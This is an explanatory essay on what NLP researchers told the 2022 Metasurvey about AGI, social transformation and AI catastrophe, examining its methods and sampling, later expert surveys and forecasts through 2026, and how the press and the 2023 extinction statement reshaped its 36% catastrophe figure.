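# What language-technology researchers said in 2022 about AGI and AI catastrophe, and what followed

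## How the 2022 survey asked its questions and who answered

Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) build and study computer systems that handle human language, such as translation programs, search engines and chatbots. Their main professional body is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose conferences and journals publish much of the field's work. In May and June 2022, eleven researchers, including Julian Michael and Samuel Bowman of New York University, ran an opinion poll of the field called the NLP Community Metasurvey. Most of its 32 statements concerned disputes within the field over things like peer review and benchmarks. Four were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with human-level ability across most tasks, and the chance that AI could transform society or cause a catastrophe this century.

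By mid-2022 the field had large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word from huge amounts of text and can then translate, summarize or answer questions with little further training. OpenAI had published GPT-3 in 2020, and Google had presented PaLM in April 2022. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) write in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, their peer-reviewed account of the survey, that both models had revived talk of AGI among researchers. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, so the respondents answered before most people outside the field had typed a question to such a system.

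Researchers were arguing that spring about scaling, which means improving models by using more computing power and data with largely existing methods. DeepMind had just shown Gato, a single model that could handle many different tasks, and people disagreed about whether a bigger Gato would lead to AGI or whether it only combined many narrow skills, each of them mediocre. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the argument as prominent on Twitter. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called DeepMind's approach short-sighted, and Yann LeCun, Meta's AI chief, also doubted that scale alone would be enough.

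### A format from philosophy

The survey's design came from the PhilPapers Surveys, run by the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers. In 2009 they asked professional philosophers thirty questions and then, in a separate "metasurvey", asked philosophers to predict how their colleagues had answered. Bourget and Chalmers (2013), in *What Do Philosophers Believe?*, explained why the predictions mattered. Every field has received wisdom, the views a writer can assume without argument. Bourget and Chalmers thought this was more likely to be what most people in the field think most of their colleagues believe than what most people in the field believe. A philosopher may then drop a good argument from a paper because she thinks her colleagues reject its premise, when most of them accept it.

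Bourget and Chalmers, in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, found that philosophers were rather bad at predicting their profession's views. On many questions, the average prediction was off by 20 percentage points or more. For example, respondents expected an even split on whether there is a real distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, but the actual split was 71 to 29 in favor.

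Michael and his coauthors suspected something similar in NLP, where researchers learn about each other's opinions largely from conference talks and social media, and so hear most from people who are already prominent or controversial. In *Call for Participation in the NLP Community Metasurvey*, dated 19 May 2022, Michael (2022) invited researchers to help expose the difference between "what people think" and "what people think people think", and admitted that the team had picked "a subjective and biased subset of questions". The team had brainstormed a long list of publicly disputed issues, voted on it, and kept about thirty. They then tested drafts on about 26 people, mostly in the United States, and reworded statements in response to complaints.

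### From a statement to a percentage

Each item was a statement that took a side, and respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". The survey deliberately had no neutral option, so that respondents would work out which side they were on. Those near the middle were told to choose a "weakly" answer; for example, someone whose honest reaction was "depends, leaning positive" was to mark "weakly agree". Those who could not place themselves at all could choose "insufficiently informed on the issue", "question is ill-posed" or "prefer not to say".

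The authors dropped these three answers before computing percentages. The agreement rate is therefore

$$\frac{\text{agree} + \text{weakly agree}}{\text{agree} + \text{weakly agree} + \text{weakly disagree} + \text{disagree}}$$

Suppose 15 of 100 people agree, 25 weakly agree, 20 weakly disagree, 30 disagree and 10 opt out. The agreement rate is 40 out of 90, or 44%, although only 15 people agree without reservation. Leaving out the opt-outs has a modest effect, since they made up less than a fifth of the answers to every question and less than a tenth for three quarters of the questions. Merging weak answers with strong ones matters more, and Michael and colleagues warn that their totals probably include many people who do not strongly hold the opinion they marked.

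Each statement was also worded in only one direction, which can cause a framing effect, where the wording of a question changes people's answers. A standard remedy is to show a random half of the respondents the opposite statement. The authors considered this but decided against it, partly because it would complicate the analysis and partly because they thought the direction of a claim was itself informative. People who would attack an opinion would not always defend its negation, so if 57% agree that recent models are significant steps toward AGI, it doesn't follow that the other 43% would agree with a statement that they are not.

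The survey also left AGI undefined. Its designers thought any definition would strike some respondents as objectionable, so they asked people to answer according to the meaning they thought the community *should* give the term. This avoided taking sides over what the word means, but two researchers with identical opinions of GPT-3 could give opposite answers if one sets the bar for AGI at passing exams and the other at running a household. Another part of the survey treated the word "understand" the same way. Many respondents complained that they would have preferred a fixed definition there, though only 3 to 5% called the questions ill-posed.

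Each group of statements ended with meta-questions, which asked respondents to predict what share of their colleagues would agree. Respondents chose one of five bands: 0–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80% or 80–100%. The authors treated each choice as the midpoint of its band and averaged the midpoints. If half the respondents pick 40–60% and the other half 60–80%, the predicted agreement is 60%.

This measure is coarse because no prediction can fall below 10% or rise above 90%, and people who have no idea tend to choose the middle. Respondents' confidence was also a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the preprint of the same paper, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) found the largest average error, 20.9 points, among the few who called themselves completely confident, and the smallest, 18.5 points, among those who were only slightly confident.

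Michael and colleagues had a decent reason to trust the comparison between predictions and answers more than the answers alone. Many statements contain vague words such as "plausible", and a respondent may tick "agree" to side with a camp as much as to report a belief. They suggest reading the answers as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". Since the same vagueness affects the predictions, a large gap between predictions and answers should reflect a real misperception.

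Respondents were predicting the views of the whole field, but their predictions could be compared only with the views of those who answered the survey. Sometimes one can check whether this matters. About 82% of respondents wanted NLP to draw more on neighboring sciences, against a prediction of 53%. Academics, who made up most of the sample, favored the idea more than people in industry did, but 68% of those in industry also supported it, so the makeup of the sample cannot explain the whole gap.

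### The four results

The statements on AGI and major risks appear here in shortened form, with the figures that Michael and colleagues published in 2023.

| Statement | Agreed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
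| Decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |

Three of the predictions are almost exactly right. The paper concludes that researchers knew AGI was controversial. That may be so, but people who didn't know and guessed near the middle would also have given roughly 56 or 57%. The 37% for catastrophe is better evidence that researchers knew their colleagues' views, because it is further from the middle.

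The exception is social change, where agreement exceeded the prediction by 16 points. Some research on the wisdom of crowds has found that when only a well-informed minority knows the answer to a factual question, the answer that is more popular than people expected is right more often than the answer with the most votes. Choosing answers this way has a more mixed record for predictions of the future, and Michael and colleagues do not treat the surprises in their survey as evidence that a view is correct.

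### Who answered

Anyone doing NLP research could take the survey. The team advertised it on Twitter, through the ACL's mailing list, in Slack channels, and with flyers and stickers at the ACL's 2022 conference in Dublin. They drew up a list of 568 prolific authors to invite personally, though they did not reach them all. They promised a $10 donation to charity for each completed survey, and 480 people finished it. The published results cover only the 327 who reported at least two papers in ACL venues over the previous three years. The team counted 6,323 people who met that condition, so the results cover about 5% of them.

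The 5% who answered came disproportionately from the United States, whose residents made up 58% of the sample but 35% of ACL members. China accounted for 3% of respondents compared with 9% of members, India for 1% compared with 5%, and Japan for 0.8% compared with 5%. The organizers noticed the shortage of Chinese responses while the survey was still open. They posted the survey on WeChat and wrote to highly published authors, many of them in Asia, but this had little effect. Academics made up 73% of the sample and people in industry 22%, and 41% of respondents were faculty or senior managers. About three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP, and 37% had heard of the survey there, so the sample leaned toward users of the site where the argument over scaling was loudest. The sample was 67% men and 25% women, which roughly matched attendance at an earlier ACL conference.

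The sample's American tilt may well have affected the answers about AGI. Among respondents in the United States, 61% thought that a model trained only on text could in some real sense understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. People who held that view were also more likely to see recent models as steps toward AGI; the rank correlation between the two answers was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Agreement with the AGI statement might therefore have been lower than 57% in a sample with fewer Americans. It is unclear how much lower, especially since the missing respondents were mostly in Asia, where the survey collected too few answers to show what researchers think.

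Pollsters often correct a lopsided sample by weighting, which means counting the answers of underrepresented groups more heavily. Here each respondent in China would have counted about three times. Michael and colleagues chose instead to publish the raw figures with a list of their defects. They had no reliable demographic data on the authors eligible for the survey, only on ACL members. Only about ten respondents were in China, so tripling their weight would mostly have amplified noise. Those ten were also probably unusual among researchers in China, because an American survey had reached them and they had chosen to answer it, so the extra weight might have made the results worse.

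Bourget and Chalmers were in a far better position when they surveyed philosophers in 2009. They wrote to all 1,972 philosophers on a list covering 99 departments and got 931 replies, a response rate of 47.2%. Because they knew who had not answered, they could estimate how respondents and non-respondents differed by region and gender, and they found that correcting for those differences changed each main answer by less than one percentage point. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, report that even their 2020 survey drew replies from 23% of the 7,685 philosophers they invited.

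### Two kinds of error in the 36%

Take the catastrophe figure. If the 327 respondents had been a random draw from the field, the usual 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{327}} \approx 0.052$$

or about five percentage points either way, which gives a range from roughly 31% to 41%. The true base is a little smaller because of the opt-outs, but even if a fifth of respondents had opted out the margin would stay below six points. By the same arithmetic the 57% for steps toward AGI has a lower limit just under 52%, so it would count as a majority, though not by much.

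But the formula assumes a random sample, and these respondents chose whether to take part. Suppose that researchers worried about AI were more willing to spend twenty minutes on the survey, and that among the 95% who did not take part, only 25% would have agreed. The figure for the whole field would then be about 26%, well outside the margin of error. At the philosophers' 47% response rate, the same difference between respondents and nonrespondents would have left it at about 30%. The bias could equally run the other way, with worried researchers less likely to respond, and the survey's data cannot show which happened.

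## Progress toward AGI and change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution

In the 2022 survey, 57% of respondents agreed that recent models were significant steps toward AGI, and 73% agreed that AI could plausibly transform society this century. But only 17% agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established techniques would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents had predicted that 47% would agree, and this 30-point gap between predicted and actual agreement was the largest in the survey.

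### How the answers fit together

A researcher in 2022 could have agreed that GPT-3 was a significant step toward AGI and that AI could transform society, but rejected the scaling statement. She might have thought that GPT-3 had solved one part of general intelligence, how to pick up broad knowledge from raw text, but that a machine would also need a way to keep learning after its training, which nobody had invented. She might also have expected systems somewhat better than GPT-3 to take over a lot of office work, with or without AGI. But she would have rejected the claim that existing techniques will be sufficient for *any* important problem, because a single important problem that needs a new idea makes it false.

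The published totals show that her combination of views was common. If the answers on AGI and on social change had been unrelated, about 42% of respondents would have agreed with both (0.57 × 0.73, ignoring opt-outs). The two answers were positively correlated, so the real share was probably higher. The scaling statement was accepted by 17% of respondents. Even if all of them were in this group, a quarter of respondents would still have seen progress toward AGI, thought revolutionary change plausible, and not believed that scaling would be enough.

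Opinions about AGI tended to go together. Among respondents who called understanding AGI a priority for the field (58% of the total), 74% saw recent models as significant steps toward it, compared with 37% of the rest. About one in six of all respondents saw significant progress toward AGI but did not consider understanding it a priority. Michael and colleagues report that a larger group, 23% of all respondents, thought revolutionary change plausible but did not call understanding AGI a priority. This group was nearly a third of everyone who thought such change plausible, and its members may have expected ordinary automation to cause it.

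People who thought a text-only model could understand language were more likely to see progress toward AGI (a correlation of 0.42) and to accept the scaling statement (0.30). Michael and colleagues suggest that there are "LM optimists" and "LM pessimists", but add that the correlations are weak to moderate and that individuals don't divide cleanly into the two camps.

They also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for groups of answers that vary together. The largest component, which explained 11.7% of the variation, was a pro-scaling outlook. People who scored high on it thought that models understand language and that the carbon footprint of training them is no great concern. A separate component, which explained 5.5%, combined worry about carbon and easily misused systems with the beliefs that AGI is important and getting closer. So enthusiasm for scale and belief in progress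 toward AGI were at least partly separate, and people who held one view could disagree with people who held the other about whether the carbon footprint of training is a serious concern.

### Why a surprisingly popular answer may still be wrong

The statement on social change, with its 16-point gap, had a "surprisingly popular" answer. Dražen Prelec and two coauthors proposed choosing such answers over those with the most votes.

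An invented example shows why this can work. A pollster asks 100 people whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. Sixty wrongly say yes, and on average they expect 80% of people to say the same. The other forty know that the capital is Canberra. They also know that this is a common mistake, so they expect 70% to say yes. The average prediction is then

$$0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 70\% = 76\%$$

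for yes and 24% for no. In fact 40% said no, far more than predicted, so the rule picks "no" and is right. It works because the people who know the answer also know something about the people who don't.

Nobody in 2022 had that kind of knowledge about the year 2100. The gap may also exist because many respondents were unsure and guessed near the middle, which would make any opinion that three quarters of people hold look surprisingly popular. Every statement in the survey that more than 60% of respondents agreed with was more popular than predicted. For example, 88% thought the field focused too much on benchmarks, against a prediction of 65%, and 87% expected NLP to do good in the future, against 71%.

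Applying the rule consistently would also mean accepting the forecast of an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs in the field fall by at least half from their peak. 62% expected one within 30 years, compared with a predicted 51%. A collapse of NLP and an AI-driven industrial revolution could both happen in one century, but it would be odd to be confident of both. The 16-point gap is better evidence about the field itself. A researcher who took revolutionary change seriously in 2022 probably underestimated how many colleagues did too.

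### What researchers have said since

In the call for participation, Michael described the 2022 survey as "an initial study", but no second round seems to have followed. Repeating a survey of this field is feasible. For *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility*, Thomson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 149 NLP and machine-learning researchers in 2022 and 149 in 2024, asking the same questions about reproducing results. No such repeated survey exists for AGI, so there is no direct evidence of how ChatGPT and its successors changed the 57% figure.

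The nearest successor is *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025), a survey run from November 2024 to January 2025. It received complete answers from 303 researchers in NLP, machine learning, neuroscience, linguistics and other fields. Only 29% agreed that current systems based on language models are intelligent, and about 40% thought future systems based on similar technology would be. When respondents could mark which entities they considered intelligent, language-model chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Age or career incentives may affect these views, since about 56% of students called current systems intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers did not.

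The 57% and 29% come from different questions, so they don't show a fall in agreement. The 2022 statement was about progress toward AGI, while Højer and colleagues asked whether current systems are intelligent. A person can think that GPT-3 was a large step toward AGI and still think that no existing system is intelligent. The samples also differ, since many of the 303 worked outside NLP. Similarly, only 16.2% gave building technology that meets their own notion of intelligence as a research goal, but this doesn't contradict the 58% who in 2022 wanted the field to make *understanding* AGI a priority, because people can want to study AGI's risks without wanting to build it.

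Højer and colleagues do see one change since 2022. Only 36% of their respondents marked language understanding as lacking in current systems, whereas the 2022 survey had found an even split on whether text-only models could understand language. This is weak evidence of a change, because the 2022 statement concerned what some model could do with enough data and computing power, and leaving a box unmarked in the later survey did not mean that the systems had the ability. For example, 47% of respondents also left embodiment (having a physical body) unmarked, although systems like ChatGPT have no body.

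The closest later match to the scaling statement comes from a survey of 475 people by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) panel on the future of AI research. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches to AI, including those that don't involve language. Its target was also different, because a system might solve every important problem in NLP and still fall well short of AGI. But a clear majority in both surveys doubted that scaling would be enough.

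### When researchers expect human-level machines

The 2022 survey had no questions about dates, but AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has asked for them since 2016 in its surveys of authors at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers from October 2023. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. HLMI arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2060 in AI Impacts' 2022 survey and by 2047 in its 2023 survey. Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, that date had moved by only one year.

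People often call 2047 the median answer, but it is something slightly different. Each respondent gave three points, such as the years by which they thought HLMI had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The researchers fitted a smooth curve $F_i(t)$ through each person's points, giving the probability of HLMI by year $t$, and then averaged the curves:

$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

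This average reaches 50% in 2047. If one researcher gives HLMI a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, their average is 50%, although neither thinks the odds are even.

The date also depends heavily on the wording. The half of respondents who named years for fixed probabilities gave a combined answer of 17 years away, while the half who gave probabilities for fixed years gave 34. A different group was asked about the automation of all *occupations*, rather than tasks as in the HLMI question, and their 50% date was 2116, 69 years later than the HLMI date. Since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, much of that difference is probably a framing effect, though Grace and colleagues mention other possible causes, such as the specific jobs respondents had to think about first.

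The shift toward earlier dates is more trustworthy than any one date. Even the question wording that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years, shorter than the previous survey's combined figure of 37 years. The expected date for automating all occupations, 2164 in the previous survey, also moved earlier. But the general forecasts shifted more than those for specific tasks. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later.

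In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) still treated 2047 as the most recent figure from a large expert survey. They found that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power pointed to the 2030s. Language models drafted most of the RAND report under human direction.

### LEAP's forecasts in 2026

More recent expert opinion comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. Each month the institute collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, economists and policy researchers, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record. Because the same people can answer a question again months later, the institute can check whether individuals have changed their views or the average has shifted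 because different people replied.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the LEAP survey round held from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expected date was 2050.

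The experts gave a median 80% chance of AGI this century and a median 50% chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all. Multiplying these medians gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, though the method is approximate. The experts' date for even odds was therefore later than 2050, probably in the following decade. That is later than the 2047 date for HLMI, even though LEAP's AGI leaves out physical work, which HLMI includes. This may be because the two groups of experts are different, and because LEAP's forecasters had to predict when a majority would *agree* that AGI had arrived.

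The panel's forecasts of social impact come closer to the 73% statement. LEAP used a scale from the statistician Nate Silver that ranks technologies by importance. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. For 2040, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The Industrial Revolution presumably belongs at level 8 or 9, so these experts gave something comparable by 2040 a chance of about 70% if it belongs at level 8, or 35% if it belongs at level 9. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

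Another LEAP result needed correcting. In its first round, the panel read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and develops cures for cancer. The institute first reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But the question had asked what share of LEAP panelists would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality. Someone can expect a party to get 23% of the vote without giving it a 23% chance of winning. After critics pointed out the error, the institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Respondents also had only three options, and even the slow one had AI handling about half of all freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so the 23%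 is a poor guide to how likely experts thought very fast progress was.

### How the claims have fared by December 2026

The evidence so far supports the 57% who saw the models of 2022 as significant steps toward AGI, most clearly in mathematics. In 2023 the AI authors' combined forecast was that AI would take 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, and The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, followed in November with the help of AI, about 24 years ahead of that forecast.

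Forecasters who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed 421 people's predictions for 2025. Most of these people expected HLMI within 15 years. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's "AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it" (October 2026).

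AI has progressed at a similar pace in software. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks AI can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. In spring 2026, LEAP's median expert expected this length to reach about 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 and eight hours by 2030. Before that survey round closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. By December, AI agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though "often" is a looser standard than 80%.

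If AGI means doing the intellectual work that people do, then GPT-3 and PaLM were significant steps toward it, because the general-purpose models that now write proofs and software descend from them. One can still deny that any of this leads to AGI, for instance by requiring AGI to have a body or to learn continuously as people do, and the 2022 survey left respondents free to do so.

The evidence on social change is much more mixed. AI companies have grown quickly. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion in combined annualized revenue by the end of 2025, compared with the $16 billion expected by the forecasters in Epoch AI's review. But revenue may say little about how much customers' work has changed. In "No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young..." (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen did not find widespread job losses, but they did find that employment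 of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. According to MIT Sloan's "AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?" (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match.

None of this is yet on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, but that is weak evidence against the view of the 73% who agreed with the statement. The claim was only that such change was plausible by 2100. The Industrial Revolution took decades, and an observer four years into it would have had trouble distinguishing it from a boom in the cotton trade.

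The scaling statement is harder to judge than it looks. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models took less computing power to train than outsiders had assumed. This would have surprised many of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. When Grace and colleagues asked them how much slower the previous decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input, they thought cheaper computing had mattered most, and better algorithms and researchers' effort least, though the differences were modest.

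Kaplan's account fits the view of the 83% who rejected the scaling statement, since the leading labs did more than enlarge the models of 2022, but it doesn't prove them right. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and better algorithms often reduce the computing power needed for a result that older algorithms could also have reached with more. The statement allowed for all the computing power that could exist this century, and nobody has tried the methods of 2022 with that much.

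## A "plausible" catastrophe and the 2023 extinction statement

In the survey result that made headlines, 36% of respondents agreed that "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems" could plausibly lead this century to a catastrophe no less severe than all-out nuclear war. Nearly every phrase in that statement can be read in more than one way.

### What agreement meant

A hypothetical respondent, Ana, thinks the chance of such a catastrophe is 1%. She wouldn't board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing, so she considers the danger plausible and agrees. Ben puts the chance at 30% and also agrees. Carla puts it at 5% but disagrees, because she only calls something plausible if she half expects it. The published figure groups Ana with Ben, although her estimate is much closer to Carla's. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that readers may take "plausible" to mean either merely possible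 or likely, and the difference is enormous for an event this large.

The 36% is therefore not a probability of catastrophe, and nobody can convert it into one. Suppose the people who agreed gave catastrophe a 2% chance on average and everyone else gave it 0.1%. The average over all respondents would be

$$0.36 \times 2\% + 0.64 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.8\%$$

If the two groups' averages were 30% and 5%, the overall average would be 14%. Both sets of beliefs fit the published result.

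In 2022, "this century" meant roughly the next 78 years, and small yearly risks add up over that long. A risk of one in a thousand every year would come to $1 - 0.999^{78}$, or about 7.5%, by 2100.

The word "decisions" annoyed some respondents, who commented that AI systems don't make decisions because people choose the training data, the design, the tests and whether to use the system at all. Others disagreed about what sort of accident the statement described. Some found the idea of AI starting a nuclear war ridiculous, since nobody would hand it the "big red button". Others thought that an AI system supplying one minor warning signal could cause a catastrophe by making a mistake when countries were already close to war. That scenario doesn't require AGI. The statement didn't mention AGI either, although it appeared in a group of questions about AGI and major risks. It's also unclear whether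 respondents counted cases where a terrorist uses AI to design a virus, since the terrorist makes the decision.

Some respondents objected that all-out nuclear war was far too strong a benchmark and said they would have agreed with a milder statement. Michael and colleagues infer that more than 36% of respondents were seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts. They must be right in the narrow sense that a milder statement would have drawn at least as much agreement, since anyone who thinks AI could plausibly cause a disaster as bad as nuclear war should also think it could cause one half as bad. But the paper doesn't report how many people raised this objection, so the milder statement might have drawn 38% or 60%.

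Many more people are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts than think a catastrophe is likely. The 36% figure probably overestimates the second group, because it includes people like Ana and people who only weakly agreed. Some respondents may not have estimated anything. Michael and colleagues suspect that people who answered quickly sometimes replaced a hard question with an easier one, in this case perhaps whether AI worried them.

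### Who agreed

Women (46%) and people who considered themselves members of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%) agreed more often than the sample as a whole. The sample included only 81 women, so their figure has a margin of error of about 11 points, but Michael and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. The 46% figure implies that about 33% of the respondents who weren't women agreed. Michael and colleagues suggest that women and minorities may be more pessimistic about society's ability to manage dangerous technology because past technologies have harmed them disproportionately, but this is a guess, since the survey didn't ask for reasons.

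The answers also depended on what people expected from their own field. Among those who thought NLP would have a good effect on the world in the future, 32% agreed that a catastrophe was plausible, compared with 60% of those who did not. Most of the 36% who thought a catastrophe plausible were still optimistic about NLP, because optimists far outnumbered other respondents. Out of every 100 respondents, about 87 expected NLP to do good, and 28 of them thought a catastrophe plausible, as did eight of the other 13. Michael and colleagues found that somewhat fewer respondents, 23%, held both views, probably because their count includes people who opted out of one of the questions. Even on that count, optimists were a clear majority of those who thought a catastrophe plausible.

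A respondent can hold both views without contradiction. She may think that a catastrophe is possible but unlikely, that the likely benefits justify the risk, or that the danger will come from military systems that have little to do with language. Respondents as a group also didn't want much government intervention, since only 41% agreed that governments should regulate NLP systems.

### How the 36% changed in the press

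Michael and colleagues released their preprint in August 2022, and the first headlines came in September. *New Scientist* reported that a third of scientists working on AI said it could cause a global disaster. *The Times* of London reported that a third of scientists feared judgment day from robots, without specifying that they worked on AI. *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes* (Felton, 2022) also described people who had published NLP papers as AI researchers in general. It quoted the result accurately further down, but described it as a belief that AI "could lead to humanity's destruction", a much worse outcome than the nuclear war used as a comparison in the survey.

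The figure appeared again in April 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a subject for general news, in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly overview from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. It reported that "only 36% feel that AI decisions could cause nuclear-level catastrophe". Michael and colleagues had used nearly the same words as a chart label, but they printed the full statement under it. Stanford HAI reprinted only the label, which left out "plausible" and "this century". The label for the statement on social change said that AI could "soon" transform society, although the statement's time frame ran to 2100.

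Stanford HAI credited the survey to "a group of American researchers" and linked to their paper. Many reporters credited Stanford instead. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’*, described the respondents as "surveyed by Stanford". Bove also wrote that many experts expected a watershed moment for society but that "36% don't mean that as a positive". The 73% and the 36% were responses to separate statements, but Bove treated them as answers to one question about whether AI's effects will be good or bad.

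Other outlets made different changes. BigDATAwire (2023) replaced AI systems with AGI, and Fortune (2023) described the respondents more broadly as "A.I. and computer science researchers". The Jerusalem Post took "nuclear-level" to describe the kind of disaster and asked how AI could lead to a nuclear catastrophe. IT-Online made the largest change, in a story based on data from the company Atlas VPN. It said more than a third of "credible AI experts" believed AI *will* cause a nuclear-level catastrophe this century. Koberg (2023), writing for Fox News, attributed the 36% more accurately, to the NLP research community and to a study that Stanford's report had only highlighted.

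### Twenty-two words about extinction

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy, published its *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The statement is a single sentence, which says that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should rank as a global priority, along with other dangers to whole societies like pandemics and nuclear war.

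*A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement by the day of its release. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on neural networks. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. The Center for AI Safety wrote in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that it had confirmed each signature by email or personal contact and that Meta's leaders had not signed. Yann LeCun, the third winner of that Turing Award, was among those who did not sign.

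In March, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had published a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. More than a thousand people signed it that month, but few came from the leading labs. The organizers of the extinction statement kept it short on purpose. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he didn't want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. People who disagreed about how AI might cause a disaster and what to do about it could all sign a single sentence.

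Hendrycks also wanted to correct a misperception, even among people in AI, that there were only "a handful of doomers". He told Roose that many researchers expressed such worries in private. NLP researchers probably weren't making this mistake in 2022, since they predicted almost exactly how many of their peers would agree with the catastrophe statement. But a person can find a catastrophe plausible without being a doomer, so Hendrycks may still have been right that people underestimated how many researchers held the stronger view.

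The center titled its press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds like a comparison of how large the two risks are. That went further than the statement itself, whose signers had agreed only that both risks belong among the world's priorities.

### Why the survey and the statement measure different things

The extinction statement differs on almost every point from the survey item that 36% of respondents agreed with, though it can look like a public, signed version of the same worry.

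| | Catastrophe statement in the 2022 survey | Extinction statement of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | Human extinction |
| Cause | Decisions by AI systems | AI, in any way |
| Probability | "Plausible" | Not stated |
| Deadline | This century | None |
| Policy demand | None | Make reducing the risk a global priority |

A researcher could agree with the survey's statement but refuse to sign the center's. She might fear that a faulty warning system will start a nuclear war but think that some people would survive it. Or she might think extinction is possible and still want governments to spend their time and money on something else.

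Another researcher could sign the center's statement and disagree with the survey's. He might put the chance of extinction from AI this century at 0.5%, which he considers too low to call plausible, and still think that preventing it should be a global priority, because 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million expected deaths. Or he might expect the danger to come mainly after 2100.

A list of signatures also can't show what share of a field holds a view. Two hundred AI professors would be 20% of a profession of 1,000 but 2% of a profession of 10,000. The people who didn't sign include some who disagreed, some who agreed but disliked the wording, and some who never saw the statement. Roose reports that the organizers first showed it to a few prominent experts, and that it then reached several major labs, where some employees signed. People who thought the statement was wrong had no way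 to record their disagreement on it. The 2022 survey had serious problems with who responded, but it recorded disagreement, which came from 64% of respondents.

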